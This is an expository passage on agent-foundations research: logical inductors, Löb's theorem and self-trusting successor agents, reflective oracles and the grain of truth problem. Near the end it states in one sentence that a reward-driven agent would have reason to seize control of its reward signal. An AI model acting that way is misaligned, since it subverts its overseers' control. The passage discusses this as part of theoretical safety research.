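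Many of the shares a trader holds will concern unsettled questions, so Garrabrant and colleagues define winning by the value of its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is any way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with everything on the list so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

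Suppose, for example, that a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks a little money until the proof appears on the list, and after that makes 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can't prove A or B individually. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

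A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The main theorem is that one exists for every deductive process. The criterion is a weaker form of an old argument for probability theory, which holds that if your beliefs break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell you bets that are certain to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who knows a mathematical fact you haven't worked out can also sell you such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficient strategy can profit from the prices without limit.

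### Selling sevens

The digits of pi show how the criterion forces a price to be reasonable. An efficient trader has time to calculate the *n*th digit by day *n*, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the fourth position is already too large to write out in full, but the sentence "the digit at that position is a 7" is still short.

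Suppose the market prices each of these sentences at 0.30. A trader sells one share per digit, taking in 30 cents each time and owing $1 whenever the digit is a 7. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, it gains 20 cents on average. Over 1,000 trades it takes in $300, pays out about $100 and keeps about $200. At other prices, the average results are:

| Price of "this digit is a 7" | Seller's gain over 1,000 trades | Buyer's gain over 1,000 trades |
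|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $200 | −$200 |
| 0.12 | $20 | −$20 |
| 0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.05 | −$50 | $50 |

But a trader that sold a share every day would build up more and more open bets, because the digits take longer and longer to settle. In the plausible world where every unsettled digit is a 7, it would lose 70 cents on each bet, or $700 on 1,000 of them. Its net worth would then have no lower bound, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof avoids this by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, so it never has more than one share's worth open. This makes it much slower, but its winnings still have no upper bound if the price is too high infinitely often. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price has to converge on 0.10.

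This assumes that the digits are hard to predict. More precisely, a tenth of the statements must be true in any part of the list that an efficient rule picks out, even if the rule uses the market's prices. If some efficient rule could pick out positions where 7s were more common, a trader could use it, and the price would have to rise at those positions.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

The proof gives an actual algorithm, which has four steps.

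The algorithm begins by listing every efficient trader. Nobody can tell in general whether a program is efficient by reading it, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial (a formula such as *n*² + 5) and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If the program produces a valid set of orders for day *n* within the limit, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise that trader makes no trades that day. On day *n*, the algorithm uses the first *n* traders on the list.

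The next step caps the traders' losses. Each trader comes in many versions, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down any order that could cost a version more than its budget in some plausible world, and shuts a version down once its budget is gone in one of those worlds. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a version with a big enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

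The algorithm then pools all the versions into one trader, giving trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. These weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than $2. If any one trader's winnings were unbounded, the pool would receive a fixed fraction of them, less at most $2, so its winnings would be unbounded too. The algorithm therefore only needs to find prices that the pool can't exploit.

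The last step is to find prices at which the pool can't profit. Starting from any set of prices, a rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the pool would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative and stopping at 0 or 1. If the pool would sell 0.2 shares at a price of 0.30, the new price is 0.10. This rule is continuous because the traders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for nothing, and it can't profit from any of these. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to the unchanged ones that the pool can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. The pool's total gains therefore never exceed $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

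The learning happens through the budgets. A trader that has made money can place bigger bets, so it has more influence on the pool's orders and therefore on the prices, while one that keeps losing gradually loses influence.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being impossible to exploit efficiently, and proved that ten others follow. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning, because an ad hoc definition would be unlikely to imply so many properties it wasn't designed to produce.

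The theorems apply to every logical inductor, provided the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent. The price of every sentence converges. If it didn't, it would keep swinging between a lower and a higher value, and a trader could buy low and sell high forever while holding at most one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The price of a theorem tends to 1 and that of a refutable sentence to 0, and if A and B can't both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

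The market can give theorems high prices before anyone has proved them. Suppose an efficient program can list statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of them theorems. Then the price of φₙ on day *n* tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the proof of φₙ doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ, a market that had learned the pattern by day 50 would price φ₅₀ near 1 that day, about three trillion years before its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who begins to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones.

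The prices also come to reflect relations between statements. If exactly one of several efficiently listed statements is provably true for each *n*, the sum of their prices on day *n* tends to 1, long before anyone can tell which one is true. This implies inductive coherence, and together with the result about the digits of pi, it brings the two partial answers into one method.

Calibration is harder to state, because a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of pi determines whether the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 0.50. After a cluster of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences priced at 0.50 so far will have been true. After a later cluster of a trillion false ones, at least 90% will have been false.

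The theorem covers any efficiently computable list of statements, each of which the axioms can prove or refute. If infinitely many of them are priced between *a* and *b* on the day they come up, and the share of these that are true converges, it converges to a value between *a* and *b*. If the share never converges, it still keeps returning to values in or arbitrarily near that range. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee when an efficient program can find out how each prediction turned out before the next one is due. In that case, the average error tends to zero.

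### Trust without proof

Self-trust is the property closest to MIRI's worry about successors. Unlike an agent facing the Löbian obstacle, a logical inductor can trust its later prices without a proof. Roughly, the theorem is

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

In words, today's price for φ, on the assumption that its price will be above *p* on some later day, should be at least about *p*. The theorem holds in the limit, for efficiently computable lists of statements. The later day can be any day *f*(*n*) after day *n*, as long as *f*(*n*) is computable in time polynomial in *f*(*n*) itself.

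Paradoxical sentences require an exception. Let φ be "the price of this sentence on that later day will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so today's price for φ, conditional on that, should be near 0. The theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold, which rises gradually from no to yes over a narrow band of prices. A logical inductor still handles such sentences well. For the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.80", the price converges on 0.80 and stays so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.80 it will fall on.

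The same approach gives a kind of trust in the axioms. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can't settle it. One of the seventeen wishes was that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more cases. Logical inductors don't do this, and no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can.

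These theorems partly support Soares's expectation that a well-designed probabilistic reasoner wouldn't face the same obstacle as one that relies on proof. But they are only about beliefs. An agent deciding whether to build a successor also has to know whether the successor will want the right things and act on them.

### What the theorem doesn't give

Nearly all the guarantees are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. So the criterion never determines the right price for a given sentence on a given day.

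Logical induction differs in an important way from Shannon's account of chess, which was MIRI's model for what a theory could do. Shannon's calculation finds the best moves in every position, so a programmer can compare a shortcut with the ideal answer in an endgame small enough to work out fully. Nobody can check a practical reasoner's estimate against a logical inductor this way, because two logical inductors can disagree about the same sentence for an arbitrarily long time before they agree.

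There is also no computable limit on how long a logical inductor takes to learn a theorem. Suppose a computable rule took any sentence and any margin, and gave a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. You could then search for a proof of any sentence while watching its price. If it was a theorem, you would eventually find the proof. If it wasn't, its price would settle below 1, so for a small enough margin you would eventually see the price outside the margin after the day the rule gave. Either way you would find out whether the sentence was provable, and no program can do that for every sentence. So no logical inductor can have such a rule.

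The weights in the 2016 algorithm show roughly how slow learning could be. The pool can never gain more than $1, and the rest of the pool can lose at most $2, so trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars can win at most 3 × 2⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ dollars. If the trader who sells sevens were tenth on the list with a $3 budget, that ceiling would be $24,576, or about 123,000 digits at 20 cents each. If it were thousandth, the ceiling would be more than 10³⁰² dollars. The market might correct the price much sooner, but this argument doesn't guarantee that.

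Each day's computation is also enormous. To cap losses, the algorithm must find the worst plausible world for each trader, and just 100 independent sentences can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations. It then searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't give an overall running time, because it depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, but they called it "abysmal". They never intended logical inductors for practical use. They compared them with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, whose idea of weighting experts by accuracy and simplicity is now common in machine learning.

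Even with enough computing power, there is no obvious way to make the algorithm concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The algorithm also comes with no guarantee about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if a proven theorem were false. Decision theory needs such a guarantee because an agent has to consider actions that its program won't take.

A logical inductor is also less transparent than its short definition suggests. Its designers understand the market completely, but the patterns it learns are in the traders, which are all the efficient programs. In Taylor's terms, the market is top-level reasoning, and a successful trader could be a subsystem that nobody understands. The theorem limits how much such a trader can win, but doesn't make the trader easier to understand.

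Later accounts mostly restate the result or point to the same gaps. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented the same criterion more briefly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credited the theory with many desirable properties, but noted that it gave neither upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can do nor effective estimates of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a task. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents the 2016 construction as one answer to logical uncertainty.

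The 2016 paper suggested a way to build a practical version. The framework also works with a smaller class of traders, such as those whose running time grows in proportion to *n*, although the resulting market would miss some patterns. One could choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then use gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. Garrabrant and colleagues thought it plausible that this would handle logical uncertainty well, but they hadn't tried it.

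## What the theorems about self-reference prove

A logical inductor can trust its own later beliefs because it doesn't require proof. MIRI had earlier studied agents that act only on what they can prove. These agents run into paradox when they reason about anything as intelligent as themselves.

No program can correctly predict what every program will do, because for any predictor you could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can meet this problem when it judges its own reasoning, judges a successor that reasons the same way, or plays a game against an equal that is trying to predict it.

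### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system S that is strong enough for arithmetic, and write □φ for "S proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only if S can already prove φ, which makes the guarantee redundant. When φ is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's result about consistency, that a system that proves it will never prove 0 = 1 must also prove 0 = 1.

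Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short derivation of why a system can't trust all its own proofs. Suppose S proves □φ → φ for every φ. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence γ that S can prove equivalent to "S doesn't prove γ". Then:

1. By the construction of γ, S proves that if γ is provable, γ is false.
2. By its trust in itself, S proves that if γ is provable, γ is true.
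3. So S proves that γ isn't provable.
4. But that is equivalent to γ, so S has now proved γ.
5. S can recognise its own proofs, so it also proves that γ is provable, which contradicts step 3.

### Too little trust, and too much

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked out what this means for a simple agent. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the agent doesn't fully trust can propose something else, but it must prove that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. If everything the agent's formal theory proves is true, the agent never takes an action with lower expected utility than the default.

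Now suppose the agent is to be rewritten as a new version built on the same plan, which will act on any proof its own checker accepts. To show that the rewrite is safe, the old version has to prove that if the new version's theory proves an action to be at least as good as the new default, then it really is. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust when both versions use the same theory. A theory that included it could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, so the checker would approve any action, including a disastrous one.

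Fallenstein and Soares thought the difficulty went beyond formal proof, and gave an informal example they called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point, but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, it will be in the same situation a moment later. It will then either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment, and nobody ever presses the button.

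An agent using ordinary set theory avoids this mistake, because it can't prove that its successor is trustworthy and so presses the button itself. But for the same reason it can't approve rewrites that are obviously fine. A good solution has to allow the rewrites without bringing back the procrastination.

One partial solution uses a series of theories. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites it is down to T₀ and can't justify another. Soares agreed that starting with a much larger number than seven would help in a sense, but didn't think it addressed the underlying problem.

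Fallenstein and Soares thought another series more promising because each theory in it trusts the *next* one, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust covers only claims that something checkable holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*". It excludes claims such as "somebody will eventually press the button", which no amount of waiting can refute. The agent can still put its comparisons of expected utility into the permitted form if rewards count for less the later they arrive and everything involved is computable.

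### A tower of proof checkers

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements some of this theory in working software. HOL, or higher-order logic, is the logic behind a family of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs. Kumar and others had already described HOL inside HOL. Outer HOL is the system that people use, and inner HOL is the mathematical object that they prove theorems about. Kumar and others had also proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every interpretation of its terms that satisfies its axioms.

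The missing part was a link between truth in a model and truth in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that takes a statement, builds a model in which its terms mean the same as they do in outer HOL, and proves that the meanings match. The result is a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

Gödel's theorem means that outer HOL can't do this without assuming something that inner HOL doesn't. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size that you can't reach by building up from smaller ones. If a set is smaller than that size, so is the set of all its subsets. If you combine fewer than that many sets, each of them smaller, the result is still smaller. The size of the set of whole numbers has both properties, since these steps only turn finite sets into other finite sets, but an inaccessible cardinal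 must be larger. A collection this large can serve as a complete universe of sets, which gives inner HOL a model.

Set theorists often assume that inaccessible cardinals exist, though this can't be proved from the ordinary axioms. If outer HOL assumes one, it can trust the proofs of an inner HOL that assumes none. In general, a system that assumes *n* + 1 inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, can trust the proofs of a system that assumes *n*.

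Fallenstein and Kumar's example was an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. One option is to forbid updates from changing the part that checks updates, so that somebody only has to verify that part once. If updates can change the checker too, each version has to be able to rely on proofs about later versions that will themselves rely on proofs.

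Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any updates it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The first version installs *v* only if it gets a proof that, for every *t*, *t* nested inaccessibles imply Safe(*t*, *v*). Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem shows that, given such a proof, *t* + 1 inaccessibles imply Safe(*t*, *v*). This requires one extra inaccessible, but *v* has one fewer update left than the version that installed it, so the two changes cancel out. Later versions can use the same rule, and nobody has to choose the number of updates in advance, as they would with T₇. The argument still assumes that there are *t* nested inaccessibles for every *t*, which follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity.

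The software proves these trust theorems automatically, but Fallenstein and Kumar didn't build the operating system. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external expert called the results an important milestone but noted that HOL still seemed to lack a proof checker that could run inside it, which a self-updating program would need. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation had run into difficulties the theory hadn't suggested, mostly because HOL allows one definition to apply to many types of object. The next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL that reasoned this way. A year later, Soares reported that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

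In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) has since built a small self-modifying system that checks proofs about its own changes. The system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level can change how the level below works. A person or a language model proposes a change along with a proof that it preserves the behavior of everything that already worked, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. For example, the system accepted a rule that lets a number act as multiplication, so that "2 3 4", which used to mean nothing, evaluates to 24. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

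The conditions for accepting a change can also change, subject to a check one level up. This design is close to Fallenstein and Soares's agent, which also relied on a small trusted checker and an untrusted source of ideas. But it is much easier to prove that a change leaves old behaviour intact than to prove that it does good in the world, and Amin lists the theory of repeated self-trust among the open questions.

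### Agents that use probabilities

An agent that only needs to be fairly confident in its successor avoids Löb's theorem, but it may still be vulnerable to paradox. Fallenstein and Soares noted that an earlier system by Christiano and others, which used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched some positive results about when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no incentive to change itself. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every situation it might face. If the agent's success depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by rewriting itself that it couldn't get by choosing the right policy at the start.

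Demski and colleagues didn't find this very satisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation has no later self to trust. A more realistic agent decides what to do as each situation comes up, and their first proof for that case assumes that its separate decisions never work against each other. They called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good. They then tried weaker assumptions, but presented all the results as preliminary.

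### Equals that predict each other

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's code. Each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs' formal system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. As long as the system proves only true things, neither program will cooperate with an opponent that defects. This argument assumes the programs have unlimited time to search. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for programs with limited time and memory.

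Cooperation is an easier case, because both programs act in ways that make their predictions come true. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player will choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails, but then the first can predict that and choose tails as well, so no pair of definite choices is stable. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

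Game theorists solve this by letting players randomise. If both choose heads half the time, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. But game theory starts from a list of the players, whereas in the real world a player is a physical object like any other. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted agents that could treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, which AIXI can't do.

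Their solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A query to it consists of a program M, which always outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction *p*. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. M can flip coins, and it can consult the same oracle. The rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
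- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
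| 0 | 1 | Always yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Always no |
| 1 | 0 | Always no |

Only the middle row is consistent. If the oracle answers yes less than half the time, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes. If it answers yes more than half the time, it should always answer no. Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes to this query with probability 1/2, which avoids the paradox.

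Fallenstein and colleagues proved that consistent answers exist for all programs at once, even though each answer can affect many others. For a finite list of queries, they assume that the programs ask only about queries on the list, and only a limited number of times. The chance that each program outputs 1 then depends continuously on the probabilities of the oracle's answers.

We can treat each query as a player in a game who chooses yes or no. The payoff for yes is the chance that the program outputs 1, and the payoff for no is *p*. The player should choose yes if that chance is above *p*, no if it is below, and either if they are equal, which are exactly the oracle's rules. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so there is always a consistent set of odds. The full construction adds extra players because a program may query the oracle several times with the same question,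 and the answers must be independent.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + (utility of action 1 − utility of action 0)/2, which here is 0.375. It asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0.

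This still works if the world contains other agents consulting the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, the agents choose heads half the time without being told to randomise, because the randomness comes from the oracle.

### The grain of truth problem

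Those agents already know what kind of opponent they face, but real players have to learn it. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game will end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each makes the best choices according to its beliefs, and if those beliefs give the others' actual strategies positive probability. They called this second condition a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the others are also choosing the best strategies according to their own beliefs. So the problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face.

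*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until its partner defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This strategy is of the same kind, so the set of such strategies contains its own best responses. But if you add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. This is typical, because a player that works out the best response to every strategy in a set usually has to be more powerful than all of them.

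Reflective oracles solve the problem because they let programs reason about equally powerful programs. Leike and colleagues took the set of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow, which includes every strategy an ordinary computer can follow. A player who is uncertain which strategy in the set it faces can use the oracle to compare its options, so its best response is also in the set.

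Leike and colleagues also considered players who don't know the rules of the game. A grain of truth isn't enough for these players, because if a single wrong move might do permanent damage, a cautious player may never try the moves that would show its beliefs to be mistaken. The players instead use Thompson sampling, in which each picks one hypothesis at random, according to how probable it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore enough to learn, and in any computable game they converge on strategies where no player can gain more than a tiny amount by being the only one to change.

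No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that get closer to the right answer, though you never know how close the current guess is. For example, you can guess that a program will run forever, and change your guess if it stops. Your guess will eventually be right, but while the program is running you can't be sure that it is right yet.

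The algorithm for the oracle works in a similar way. At stage *k*, it searches for approximate answers to the first *k* queries that are consistent with what the programs do in their first *k* steps. It then tries to extend these answers to the next stage, and backtracks if it can't. The answers eventually settle, but the algorithm can't detect when it has made its last correction. Computability in the limit therefore gives an engineer no way to get an answer of known accuracy by a deadline.

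In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found a gap in the 2016 solution, though Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and didn't fully or correctly state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and make the best choices according to their own beliefs. The 2025 paper supplies that proof, extends the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, and simplifies many of the earlier proofs.

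All of this depends on the players sharing one oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each must choose a side. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A shared oracle settles which one they play, but if the drivers had different oracles, one might choose left and the other right. Real agents would have to do this part of the coordinating themselves, so the theorem is better evidence that mutual prediction is logically consistent than that separately built agents would achieve it.

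### Agents that predict themselves

An agent with a reflective oracle can also have consistent beliefs about its own future actions, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed one that does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) bases a theory on self-prediction. Unlike AIXI, its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict both what they will see and what they will do.

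An agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will do. Two identical copies that recognise their similarity therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the 2015 agents, which used causal reasoning, would have defected. Reflective oracles are compatible with either way of deciding, so the theorems about them don't settle which decision theory is right.

Meulemans and colleagues also argued that agents don't need to be told to look for similarities between themselves and others. Like Solomonoff's predictor, their ideal agent gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two different agents, since the description can reuse code. So the agent starts out expecting others to be somewhat like itself. They used reflective oracles to show that a set of hypotheses including every computable universe can contain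 a grain of truth even when the universe contains such agents.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge on a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs about itself and the others. They also defined a stronger equilibrium, based on how similar the agents really are, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach it. Two copies of an agent that wrongly believe they are unlike each other could both keep defecting, and might never see what would have happened if they had cooperated.

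## Could these theorems become parts of a working agent?

MIRI mostly discouraged people from seeing logical inductors and reflective oracles as parts for a machine, one to form its beliefs and the other to predict other agents. When a reviewer objected in 2016 that MIRI's methods would take exponential time, Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. It had started with uncomputable ideals like Solomonoff's predictor, so he counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress, mainly because it was computable. Soares hoped the work on HOL would encourage people who write verification software to make tools for safety-critical programs that change themselves. That work wasn't a step towards an AI built from theorem provers either.

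Others did expect the pieces to fit together eventually. Rice and Manheim quote Demski as expecting that "at some point we will be able to build agents from the ground up". They also quote Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2006 that success in AGI would take enough mastery of rationality to build a working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands. Dewey wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* that a really satisfying result would combine the separate theories into one description of an agent, perhaps an expanded AIXI, leaving efficiency aside.

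### Four cases for the research

These remarks conflict only if the research has a single purpose. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments that people have made for the research or that critics have attributed to its supporters.

| Case | What the research has to produce |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, with or without an exact theory |
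| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one agent from |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict any agent, including a black box |

The claim that HRAD is incidentally useful is the easiest to defend, because it can be true even if HRAD doesn't deserve priority over other research. Wei Dai, a cryptography pioneer who had worked on decision theory, argued that it helps people understand how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail. But Dai also worried that such work might advance AI's capabilities more than its safety, and gave this as a reason for having stopped.

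MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Yudkowsky compared aligning an AI without it to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that clearer but still inexact ideas about rationality are too far removed from AGI to help much. They would have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, and that understanding would then have to improve the design of an AGI. Shah argued that an inexact theory stops being reliable after one such step, and he expected MIRI's theories always to be inexact.

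Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though John Wentworth, another safety researcher, was working towards it. Wentworth compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from the laws governing its particles, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

Only precise specification, the builder's account, needs the theorems to lead to a buildable agent.

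### Putting the parts together

An agent built from these theorems would get its beliefs from a logical inductor, its model of other agents from a reflective oracle, and its actions from a decision rule. It would also need goals that refer to things in its model of the world.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, but a working agent also needs beliefs about things like rooms and people. Soares suggested that uncertainty about the physical world is logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail, plus uncertainty about where in the universe you are. If so, good tools for logical uncertainty would probably work for ordinary empirical reasoning too. But the agent would still need a way to use the laws of physics to work out the probability that there is a cup on the table.

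The inductor and the oracle are also hard to combine. The inductor's prices become reliable only eventually, but the proof that agents with a shared oracle play a Nash equilibrium assumes that they get correct answers immediately. The designers can't build an agent that uses the oracle, and if they replace it with the inductor, the proof no longer applies.

Researchers still use the oracle as a part, but in proofs rather than in working agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, rather than what it will see. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and occasionally explores. Those rewards depend partly on what the agent does later, which brings back the grain of truth problem. The paper solves this by assuming a fixed reflective oracle that all the predictors can use.

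The decision rule has to evaluate actions that the agent won't take. Suppose the agent can pick up a $5 note or a $10 note, and wrongly believes that the $10 note is a forgery that would get it into trouble. It takes the $5, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Logical induction doesn't fix this, because it guarantees nothing about suppositions that turn out to be impossible. Exploring would expose the mistake, but an agent that can do irreversible damage can't safely learn what every action does by trying it.

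Soares argued that logical uncertainty is nevertheless a prerequisite here. A deterministic agent deciding whether to cooperate is comparing two mathematical statements about its own output. At least one of them is false, and the agent needs a way to assign a probability to both. He reported that progress on logical uncertainty had already led to new ideas in decision theory, but they were all at a very early stage.

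The theorems are even less useful for specifying the agent's goals. Neither one solves the diamond problem, so the designers would have to fall back on a reward signal, and the agent would have the same reason as AIXI to seize control of that signal.

### The cost of brute force

Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI works roughly by running every program up to a chosen length, for up to a chosen time, on every turn. It then follows the program with the highest proven minimum for its future reward. There are about 10¹⁵ bit strings of length 50, which is enough for six characters of ordinary text. A machine that looked at a billion of them per second would need 13 days to go through them all, without running any as programs. For strings of 100 bits, it would need about 40 trillion years.

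Planning has a similar problem. If an agent has *A* possible actions and *X* possible perceptions on each turn, looking *m* turns ahead means considering (*A* × *X*)ᵐ futures. With 4 actions, a 16-bit observation and an 8-bit reward, there are 2²⁶ combinations per turn, or about 67 million. Looking four turns ahead gives 2¹⁰⁴ futures, or about 2 × 10³¹.

### An AIXI that could play Pacman

Those last figures come from a version of Pacman that a computer learned to play. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. They kept AIXI's structure and replaced its two impossible steps.

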